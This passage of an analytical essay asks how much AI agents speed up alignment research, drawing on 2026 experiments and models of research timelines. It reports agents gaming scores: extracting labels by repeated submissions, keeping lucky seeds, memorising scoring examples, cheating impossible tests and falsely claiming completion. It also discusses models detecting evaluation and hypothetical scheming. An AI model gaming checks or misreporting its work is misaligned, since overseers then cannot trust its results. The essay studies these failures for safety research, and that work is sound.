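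Longer training runs could explain much of this drop. Suppose each round takes three hours of human work and a one-hour run. If agents do the human part ten times faster, the round takes 1.3 hours instead of four, a speedup of about 3x. With a three-hour run, the round takes 3.3 hours instead of six, a speedup of about 1.8x.

Those agents lost track of the task after a few rounds, so both estimates are probably out of date. The drop between them is more informative than either figure. Toy models give quick, clear results, so they are the part of the project most like a coding benchmark, and the speedup shrank once the team began studying the kind of model people use.

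### How correct results can add up to a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents will do more and more empirical alignment work, but they worry about what developers will conclude from it. They divide research tasks into crisp ones, where experts reliably agree about what counts as success, and fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, people's judgement is systematically flawed, so their approval is weak evidence that the answer is right.

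Alignment research has more of these hard-to-supervise tasks than capabilities research does. A capabilities team can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment team can't safely release a powerful model to find out whether it would take harmful actions. It has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results predict what the powerful model would do.

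Even tasks that seem crisp can involve such judgements. An agent that red-teams a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, set up a situation that might provoke them, interpret what the model does, and decide what to report. A company that measures coding productivity might count all of this as engineering.

Agents can therefore produce research with errors that reviewers don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be harder to find than those in human research, partly because training on human approval leaves the least visible errors in place. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make and so don't look for. In one of their examples, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. If agents also write the metrics, a flaw in one metric affects every method that agents optimise against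 it. Reviewers also have less time for each paper as agents write more of them.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, an idea physicists abandoned after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special relativity. An alignment team, however, might discover its mistake only after the developer has released a misaligned model.

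The second part of the argument applies even if every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten could be misleading if they share a false theory of how AI agents behave.

We can see how much this matters with some invented numbers. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is scheming. A safe model would pass every paper's test, and a scheming one would pass each test half the time. But there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model would pass them all.

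| Papers, all favourable | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7.9% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 7.9% |

After ten papers, the true risk is nearly 200 times what the developer would calculate by treating the papers as independent, even though none of them contains a mistake. Another 90 papers would barely change the true risk. A tenfold gain in engineering would let the team write them, and its research would be much faster by most measures of productivity.

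The team could instead use the gain to test the shared theory itself. If its experiments reduced the chance that the theory is false from 20% to 5%, the risk after ten papers would fall to about 2%. This is the best reply to Bowkis and colleagues, because faster experiments are what a team needs to test the theory. But someone has to notice that the papers share a theory, and the theory has to be testable. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some correlations will be unknown, and that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear to.

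They also have little direct evidence of how often such errors would escape review. Most of their examples from existing models are failures that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Both are easy to detect, because nobody can honestly complete an impossible task. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI output without warning them and count how many flaws they find, but concludes that the design mostly doesn't work in its current form.

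### Where success is costly to verify

METR's November update contains more direct evidence on transfer, because some of its new tasks resemble the parts of alignment research that are harder to check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

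Designing evaluations is a large part of empirical alignment research, since a team can't reduce sycophancy or scheming without a good way to detect it. Models that often complete a week's worth of engineering work still had trouble deciding what to build. Scoring philosophical arguments is about as close as any test has come to conceptual alignment research, but a model could rank ethics essays poorly and still be good at finding flaws in a safety argument.

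Training may explain the difference. Companies use reinforcement learning to improve their models at coding and mathematics, rewarding a model when its answer passes an automatic check. This method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction. Epoch AI similarly warns that its evidence that AI progress has sped up comes largely from programming and mathematics.

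But the models are improving at evaluation design. A year ago METR rated them "clearly below the bar", and it now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time, as it does for coding. If the improvement continues, models could be designing useful evaluations within a year or so, but a developer can't infer that from the 3.6-month doubling time, which is for coding.

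### How much of the week is engineering

A coding gain speeds up a team more when engineering takes up more of the team's time. By Amdahl's law, if engineering takes 40% of the time and becomes ten times faster, the same work takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the time it used to, a speedup of about 1.56x. If engineering takes 70% of the time, the same tenfold gain gives a speedup of about 2.7x.

| Share of time on engineering | Speedup on the same work | Gain if the team keeps its hours and all the extra engineering is useful |
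|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 40% | 1.56x | 2.5x |
| 70% | 2.7x | 5x |

The last column assumes that the team divides its hours as before, so it does ten times as much engineering, and that value follows a Cobb-Douglas function with the time shares as exponents. It gives the gain for a team with good uses for ten times as many experiments. If a team instead went from ten papers to a hundred on the same untested theory, the extra papers would add very little, and its real gain might be below even the middle column.

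Two of the available descriptions of how researchers work do not show which row applies to an alignment team. Kwa's 50% figure for coding covers Anthropic's researchers in general, not its alignment researchers specifically. The parameter decomposition researcher describes the team's routine in detail but does not say how many hours each part took.

If agents made the suitable work ten times faster, that researcher's estimated speedup of 3–5x would mean that such work had filled 74% to 89% of the team's time, and the estimate of 1.5–2x would mean 37% to 56%. A single project can apparently move from the bottom row of the table to near the middle row in two months, so even a good survey of the whole field could be wrong for a particular team. The researcher also thought the project was more conceptual than most safety research, and at first expected other safety work to speed up more.

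### Discounting a coding figure

A developer that wants to apply a coding result to alignment research should start with a speedup rather than a time horizon. A model with a 27-hour horizon might save a team most of its engineering time, or very little if people have to check everything it does. The speedup should also be measured against working without AI, so METR's 1.8x figure, which compares one model with another, is unsuitable.

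The developer can then adjust the figure using the team's own records. Suppose researchers used to spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week on engineering, and a company reports a tenfold coding speedup.

| Adjustment | Time the old week's work would now take | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering is 10x faster | 25.6 hours | 1.56x |
| On the team's own tasks, it is only 4x faster | 28 hours | 1.43x |
| Four of the 16 engineering hours were really judgement | 31 hours | 1.29x |
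| People spend two more hours reviewing AI's work | 33 hours | 1.21x |
| AI makes all the judgement work 1.2x faster | 28.3 hours | 1.41x |

The fall from 10x to 4x reflects the difference between benchmarks and real work. To measure that difference, the team would time a random sample of its own engineering tasks, including the time people spend explaining tasks and redoing failed ones. For the next adjustment, researchers would keep a diary for a month and note when they had to decide what to test or what a result meant, even if they were writing code at the time. They would separately record time spent looking for errors in finished AI work, to avoid counting the same checking twice.

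The last adjustment raises the figure because AI can help with judgement too, but the developer should include it only after testing how much AI helps. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from a research project that people finished after the model's training data ends, and comparing how well agents and people continue it. The project's actual results provide an answer that doesn't depend on guesses by the agents or their judges. The developer could choose projects in which an early result turned out to be misleading, and see how often the agents built on that result.

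If training runs are the bottleneck, the developer should measure the speedup in calendar time instead of staff hours. A team that saves 12 hours of work a week but still waits three days for each run may finish its project no sooner.

The 1.41x figure measures how fast the team works, so the developer shouldn't use it to estimate how much safer the next model will be. To estimate that, it could list the assumptions that most of its safety evidence relies on and record how much of the time saved went into testing them. If none of it did, the team may have sped up only the work that was already easy to check.

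## Experiments in which AI did alignment research

In 2026, several teams gave AI agents alignment problems and measured their performance. The results are more direct evidence than a discounted coding figure. In the two most detailed experiments, both from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, the agents scored well above human researchers.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, with a weak AI model in the role of the human supervisors. The weak model labels a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. The strong model might copy the weak model's mistakes, but ideally it learns the intended task and becomes more accurate than the weak model.

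The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when researchers train it on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. PGR doesn't show how large the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is. A PGR gain of 0.1 means two percentage points in this example, but it would mean only 0.2 points if the ceiling were 62%, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

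### Nine agents against two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported on agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, with a shared forum, a shared store of code, and a server that returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) for any predictions they submitted. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools, and then chose its own experiments.

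Two of the paper's authors had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including model training. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, their time would have cost a similar amount, $16,800 at $150 an hour. Unlike the researchers, though, the agents were free to invent new methods. The agents therefore beat the existing methods, but the result is weaker evidence of what two researchers could have invented in a week.

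The starting directions helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. People also set up the problem by choosing the two models, building the datasets, and removing patterns that would have let an agent guess the labels. They had also invented weak-to-strong supervision and PGR, and Bowkis and colleagues give these inventions as examples of what agents might do only at a later stage of automation. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, leaves out this work when it calls proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research".

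### Where the agents' methods worked

The researchers tested the agents' two best methods on data the agents had not used to develop them, changing only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

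In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have had a production trial. They think the tested method failed because the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences, so a more thorough attempt might succeed.

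The agents also tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked. An agent could work out the right label for a question by changing its answer to that question alone and seeing whether the PGR rose or fell. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. On mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer, and on code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

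Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Because scoring was unlimited, the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, and the results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the method works.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reuses the same research environment to study how one agent's forum posts can steer another agent. It stores the evaluator's results in advance and does not focus on whether the methods work, so it is not a replication.

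### Ten alignment failures

The August study by Chen and colleagues made cheating harder. Four agents first surveyed the published methods for fixing a failure such as sycophancy or deception. Five other agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on that failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each training run, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not extract labels by changing one answer at a time.

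The score resembles PGR. It is the share of the "safety headroom" that a method closes, which is the study's term for the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The researchers combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the headroom on three tests scores 43%, and a method that closes none of it on one test scores zero overall.

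The share of the headroom that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with hallucination at 40% and deception at 82%. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also used Petri, in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and tries to elicit bad behaviour from a model over several turns of conversation. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

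The methods reduced general ability. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's check for lost abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points, so all of these methods passed. The first version of the paper said the methods preserved general capability. The later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says they "largely" preserved it.

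Some agents still cheated. An AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was a method the study reported as its best.

### Twenty-eight researchers, one attempt each

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The study's team implemented these methods and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. For sycophancy, it closed 26% of the headroom, compared with 12% for the best human idea. On average, the agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

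The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts on each failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

The study's figures allow a rough comparison between an hour of an agent's time and an hour of a researcher's. On four of the failures, at least one human idea passed the ability check and scored above zero. Researchers submitted 20 ideas for these four, which took at most 160 hours of work. The teams of five agents needed 34.4 hours in total, or 172 agent-hours, to overtake the best of them. An agent therefore achieved about as much per hour as a researcher, and an hour cost roughly $4 in inference compared with $150 in pay. This comparison applies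 only to researchers who can't run experiments. A researcher who could test ideas for a week would presumably achieve more per hour.

The agents' advantage seems to have come from testing rather than originality. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure to lie. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This appears to conflict with the April result, but the April agents got vague directions that kept their approaches different, whereas the agents given human ideas got a complete method to improve. When five agents each started from a different human idea, they converged on similar methods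 within about 20 attempts.

### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In the most realistic part of the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not invent training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap across all ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%. Anthropic calculates that Sonnet 5's solution, which used about 2,400 examples, was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's own procedure.

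That comparison overstates how well Sonnet 5 did. Anthropic's procedure has to produce a model that behaves well in every situation its users create, while Sonnet 5 worked on only ten failures. Sonnet 5 also optimised its solution against Petri audits, and the 65% figure comes from the same kind of audit. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning. Still, several safety plans require using today's model to align a more capable successor, and this attempt got much further than April's trial on Sonnet 4.

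### Interpretability agents

There is less evidence about AI agents that study a model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current tools for reading internals give no clear benefit to agents that investigate models. Agents can also study a model's behaviour alone. Their explanations are useful if they correctly predict what the model will do in new situations.

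*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can find the feature that matches a given concept, such as a language or a safety-related topic, among more than 131,000 features inside a Gemma model. The agent writes texts that do and don't involve the concept and compares which features activate. The success rate on the benchmark's 20 tasks would measure how much of this one narrow job AI can do, but an agent that succeeds may still be unable to judge which concepts are worth looking for.

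### Is designing evaluations the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can improve almost any score, the main difficulty is finding one that is worth improving.

The August study contains good evidence that a method can score well on one test without fixing the failure the test is meant to measure. In one experiment, agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the data it was processing, and were shown their score on only one test. Their best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that test, but 2% and −11.9% on two others meant to measure the same failure. Agents that worked on a single jailbreak test had the same problem. They also found that a model could score well by refusing nearly everything, so the researchers needed a separate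 check that it still answered harmless requests. On one jailbreak test, methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem outside alignment, using recordings of Quran recitation. On the same task, one agent held back to keep its solution general, while another memorised the examples used to score it. The memorising stopped once the researchers added a paragraph saying they would also use hidden examples.

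More searching by agents may also add little once they have found a decent method. For hidden instructions, the untrained model had a Petri score of 8.7, where lower is safer. The median method lowered the score to 2.5, and the winning method lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the winning method was no safer than the median. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* offers several possible explanations. The agents may have already learned all they could from the tests, which would support the bottleneck claim. But the small models may already have been as safe as they could get, or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect with only four methods per failure.

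Even if evaluations are the bottleneck, people may not always design them. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for other research agents, with varying amounts of human direction. The agent, which ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, revised each benchmark over ten rounds, using the scores of models that attempted it and criticism from an AI reviewer. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 5 on the final versions. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

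| Human direction | Subject of the benchmark | Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging whether authors' replies answer reviewers' criticisms | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | Same | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and sources | Same | 84.4 |

The unaided agent produced a benchmark that was almost useless for distinguishing strong models, though this was a single run on a subject the agent chose itself. Among other flaws, the AI reviewer identified notes in the task files that gave away the answers and a citation to a textbook chapter the agent had never retrieved. Detailed direction helped a lot on one subject and only a little on the other. Difficulty is an incomplete measure of quality, since an agent can make a benchmark harder by making it impossible.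 The researchers therefore used AI judges to check that each benchmark was valid and feasible, but these judges ran on the same model as the agent.

Researchers can sometimes make alignment work possible to score by building in a known answer. For Anthropic's AuditBench, researchers deliberately gave 56 models hidden behaviours, so they can check whether an auditor finds them. Another Anthropic tool, Bloom, automatically generates tests for any behaviour a person specifies. Both still depend on people to think of the behaviour.

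This is a serious limit for failures that nobody has seen yet or that are too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures from those of earlier models. They also expect progress to slow on failures that appear only after days of agentic work, because agents could no longer test hundreds of ideas at half an hour each. Experiment time would then be a bottleneck too, however good the evaluation.

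The claim therefore seems right for known failures that a team can test quickly in small models. Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4 was different, because the team had a score but could not get the method to work on a larger model and new data.

### What the results would count for

Each experiment would satisfy some definitions of the threshold much better than others.

| Experiment | Speedup | Share of tasks | Researcher equivalents | Expert parity |
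|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision, April | Unknown, because nobody timed people reaching 0.97 | Nearly all the work on one problem, once people had set it | No fair rate, because the two researchers only tuned known methods | Better than the researchers' tuned methods, on one score |
| Ten failures, August | 6.4 hours to beat ideas that took up to eight hours each | Finding and testing methods, but not building the tests | About one agent per researcher who can't experiment | Not tested against top experts with time to iterate |
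| Sonnet 5 aligning Opus 4.8 | No human time to compare with | Writing training data for ten known failures | None | Close to Anthropic's full training on one kind of audit |
| Benchmark creation | Not measured | The whole process, but with a poor result unless people gave directions | None | Failed without human direction |

The August study's figures for elapsed time imply a speedup of at most 1.25x, even though the agents' methods were much better. This is a poor measure of the speedup because the agents and researchers stopped at different results. On the sycophancy problem, the speedup was enormous if people would have needed three months to match the agents' method, but small if they would have needed only one more day with a chip to test their ideas. Letting some of the 28 researchers continue until they caught up would have provided a better measurement.

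By Amdahl's law, a large speedup on one problem speeds up the whole field by much less. Suppose a project to fix a known failure takes 30 working days. A team spends 10 days choosing and checking the tests, 12 finding a method, and 8 making it work in a production model. If agents cut the 12 days to 2, the project takes 20 days, a speedup of 1.5x. If such projects make up a quarter of all alignment research, the field speeds up by about 1.09x. Even if agents did these projects instantly, the field would speed up by only 1.33x.

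These figures could underestimate the benefit if the agents solve an unusually important problem. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly for this reason. If agents found a method that worked across many kinds of task, developers could use it to train AI on work that people can't reliably judge, such as planning a research project. That could speed up much of the other three-quarters of the field. The method would have to work on large models and on questions without known answers, and the weak result on Sonnet 4 suggests that the agents had not found such a method by April.

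A developer could track the effect on its own work by measuring the time from identifying a failure to shipping a model in which outside auditors can no longer find it. That time would include building the tests, searching for a method, and discarding methods that only worked on small models.

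## Comparing the speedup with the time left

Alignment researchers who get twice as much done each year can still finish too late, because AI also speeds up the research that makes models dangerous. Under a relative definition of the usefulness threshold, AI is useful enough when researchers using it can complete the necessary alignment work before anyone builds AI with dangerous capabilities.

### The work done in time

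Let T be the number of years until dangerous capability at the old pace, before AI contributed much to research. If capabilities now advance c times as fast, danger arrives in T/c years. If alignment research advances a times as fast, each of those years brings a team-years of work, where one team-year is what the present alignment staff would achieve in a year without AI. Therefore:

alignment work done in time = a × T/c

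AI meets the definition if this is at least W, the number of team-years the problem needs.

If T = 4 and a = 1.5 (both invented values) and c = 1.9 (METR's estimate for Anthropic's models), danger arrives in about 2.1 years, and the researchers complete about 3.2 team-years of work by then. Without AI, they would have had four years and completed four team-years, so they get less done in time despite working 50% faster. If the problem needs ten team-years, a has to reach 4.75 with the same T and c.

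The comparison with four team-years assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration. If AI accounts for a factor of only 1.7, danger would have arrived in about 3.6 years without it, so the researchers have lost about 0.4 team-years to AI instead of 0.8. The deadline is the same whatever AI's share of the acceleration. It depends on whichever developer reaches dangerous AI first, so a cautious company should use its fastest rival's pace if that is higher than its own.

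The speed that alignment research needs varies enormously with the two totals. These are the values of a required when c is 1.9:

| Work needed | T = 2 years | T = 4 years | T = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 team-years | 4.75x | 2.4x | 0.95x |
| 10 team-years | 9.5x | 4.75x | 1.9x |
| 50 team-years | 47.5x | 23.75x | 9.5x |

### Adding a delay

If developers stop advancing capabilities for D years while alignment research continues, the formula becomes:

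alignment work done in time = a × (T/c + D)

| Delay | Work done at a = 1.5 | Speed needed for 10 team-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 team-years | 4.75x |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 3.2x |
| 2 years | 6.2 | 2.4x |
| 5 years | 10.7 | 1.4x |

Each year of delay adds *a* team-years of work, so a delay is worth more when AI is more useful. A one-year pause adds 1.5 team-years at today's assumed speed, and five if developers wait until *a* is 5. This is the reason for saving a limited pause for the sweet spot, though Carlsmith accepts that people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race to the brink and stop at the last moment. *D* also lasts only as long as every serious competitor pauses. If one company stops and a rival four months behind does not, the delay is about four months.

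Developers could also slow down without stopping. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra describes a spectrum between putting nearly all AI labour into building better AI and putting none into it. She thinks the step from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI might take 12 months by default, and she would want to stretch it to ten years or more. A team would need a tenfold speedup to complete ten team-years of work in 12 months, but no speedup to complete it in ten years. Cotra prefers gradual progress to a ten-year pause because ending a pause could bring a sudden jump in capability.

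### Rates that rise over time

So far a and c have stayed constant, which is unlikely if better AI keeps making research faster. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, uses a simple model in which AI's research ability, C, grows in proportion to itself:

dC/dt = kC

The solution to the model is exponential growth. Lermen notes that the model assumes AI can overcome bottlenecks such as slow experiments, limited hardware and ideas that get harder to find.

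If c starts at 1.9 and doubles every year, danger that was four years away at the old pace arrives in about 1.3 years. The amount of alignment research done by then depends on whether that research speeds up too.

| Speed of alignment research, starting at 1.5x | Team-years done in time |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1.5x | 1.9 |
| Doubles every two years | 2.5 |
| Doubles every year | 3.2 |
| Doubles every six months | 5.5 |

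When both speeds double every year, the total is the same 3.2 team-years as with constant rates, because the ratio of a to c never changes.

A more detailed model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), follows capability from the automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its baseline, this progress takes 18 months, with half of all compute going to capability research and 5% to safety. By the end, the same compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start. Growth in compute also doubles research capacity every year. Under these assumptions, the first half of this progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

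Most of the time left therefore comes early, when AI may not yet help much with alignment. Suppose alignment research runs at 1.5x speed until AI becomes good at it, and at 10x after that.

| When AI becomes good at alignment research | Time left | Team-years done over the 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18 months | 15 |
| A quarter of the way to the final capability | 7 months | 7.2 |
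| Halfway | 3 months | 4.3 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 1 month | 3.0 |

The table shows how much less work the team could get done if safety-relevant abilities arrive late, as Carlsmith fears. If AI reaches the same 10x speedup halfway through instead of at the start, the team loses more than two-thirds of the work.

### Why alignment research may gain less

Capabilities researchers can usually tell whether they have succeeded. Lermen points out that the best scores on a software-repair benchmark rose from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, has no comparable score. An automated alignment researcher would first have to settle what the word means and how a system should behave when the people instructing it disagree.

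Alignment researchers also have to show that nobody can make a system do certain things, whereas most AI research shows what a system can do, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). One success is enough to show a capability. But to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, a team needs about 3,000 test conversations without a failure, and for one in a million it needs about three million. Even then, the result applies only to conversations like those in the test.

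A model may also detect that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs of this in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Faster testing does not fix this problem and could falsely reassure researchers sooner.

Capabilities research also has more compute and stronger financial incentives behind it. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in one week of July. Companies expect better models to bring in revenue, so they have a strong reason to build the tools, training data and tests that make AI good at capabilities research. They have less reason to build these for work on a theory of scheming.

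### Why it may gain more

If alignment research depends more on labour than capabilities research does, the same AI should speed it up more. In the earlier illustration of a fourfold gain in labour, the alignment speedup a was 3 and the capabilities speedup c was 1.75. If four years remained at the old pace, alignment researchers would get about 6.9 team-years of work done, well above the four they would get without AI. This holds only if AI helps them as much as it helps capabilities researchers.

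It may also be possible to finish alignment research, because a method of supervision that kept working as models improved would permanently solve much of the problem. Capabilities researchers, by contrast, always have another model to build. However, thoroughly searching a large model's internals might take more computing power than training the model.

Cotra gives a more practical reason for optimism. Much safety research looks like ordinary machine learning research, and her friends who get large speedups from AI are safety researchers. She also suggests that AI good at AI research could help fill gaps in AI's skills, for example by making models better at moral philosophy. A company would have to choose to use its AI labour that way, and the results would be hard to score. The 2026 evidence supports her first point better than her second. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized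 Alignment Failures* shows large gains on measurable failures, but nothing comparable exists for philosophy.

Alignment research can also continue during a pause in capabilities research. With enough extra months, it could gain more from AI overall, even if it gains less in each month of work.

### Who gets the AI labour

Even AI that is excellent at alignment research won't help if companies assign it to other work. Cotra thinks this is the most likely way for their safety plans to fail. The companies have said that AI will help make its successors safe, but as of her interview in early 2026, they had not really said what fraction of their AI labour would go to this. She suggests that a company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety.

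A hypothetical example shows how much this choice matters. A company employs 1,000 capabilities researchers and 50 alignment researchers, and its AI adds the equivalent of 100,000 more people. The pace of progress in each field is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.4, an exponent estimated from chess programming. At the pace before the AI's help, danger is four years away.

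| AI workers assigned to alignment | Alignment speed | Capabilities speed | Team-years done in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6x | 6.3x | 1 |
| 4,760 (the same share as among staff) | 6.2x | 6.2x | 4 |
| 33,400 | 13.5x | 5.4x | 10 |
| 50,000 | 15.9x | 4.8x | 13 |

The calculation leaves out experiment compute, and an exponent of 0.4 could be badly wrong for increases this large. Still, 100 AI workers would triple the alignment team's labour but leave the team further behind than if the company had no AI.

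Pessimists expect companies to use human-level AI mostly for capabilities work, because that is where they assign most of their staff now. When a company builds AI as good as its staff, a rival will probably be only months behind, so the company will have the same reason to stay ahead. One reply is that today's models are not dangerous enough to justify a large shift to safety, and that companies will behave differently when models are more dangerous. That may be true, but a company could make this promise more believable by starting the shift now. OpenAI reportedly did not keep its pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team, which is a discouraging precedent.

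Another reply is that the share does not have to rise, because if a company keeps 5% of its labour on alignment, AI will multiply that 5% along with everything else. In the second row of the table, both fields speed up equally, and the team completes four team-years, the same as it would have without AI. Keeping the share constant is therefore enough only if the same division of labour would have been enough without AI.

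Companies may also need alignment to make their AI work at all. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that alignment problems could hold back capabilities, because companies cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. Customers also want agents that ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page. But these incentives encourage work on failures that people notice. A scheming model that did excellent work until it had a chance to seize control would cause its developer no losses before then.

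Outside pressure could change the division, though each option has problems. Cotra doubts that a law requiring half of compute to go to safety would be easy to enforce, since inspectors would need deep technical knowledge to decide what counts. She thinks a similar private agreement between companies would probably run into antitrust law. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that when a company uses compute for safety, it has less for serving customers or advancing the frontier. Philanthropic funders could buy AI labour for alignment themselves, and Cotra suggests that they hold chips or shares in chip makers in case prices soar. But a company with a large lead might refuse to sell access to its best model.

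She would rather see companies raise safety's share of their internal AI use gradually as models improve, since large organisations are bad at sudden changes. A company could also give its alignment teams each new model for a month before anyone used it for capabilities research. This would work like a one-month delay at every release, provided the company held back its capabilities work during that month.

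### When the work falls due

The formula compares totals, but researchers need some of the work much earlier than the rest. The concept of a safety tax can help describe this timing. It is the investment in safety, relative to capabilities, needed to keep a technology safe at a given stage of its development. For most technologies, the tax depends on the technology alone, since better solar panels, for example, do not help anyone do safety research or negotiate treaties. AI can change both the tax and people's ability to meet it. Automating capabilities research before safety research raises the tax, while the reverse order lowers it. AI that helped rivals reach agreements would make a high tax easier to meet.

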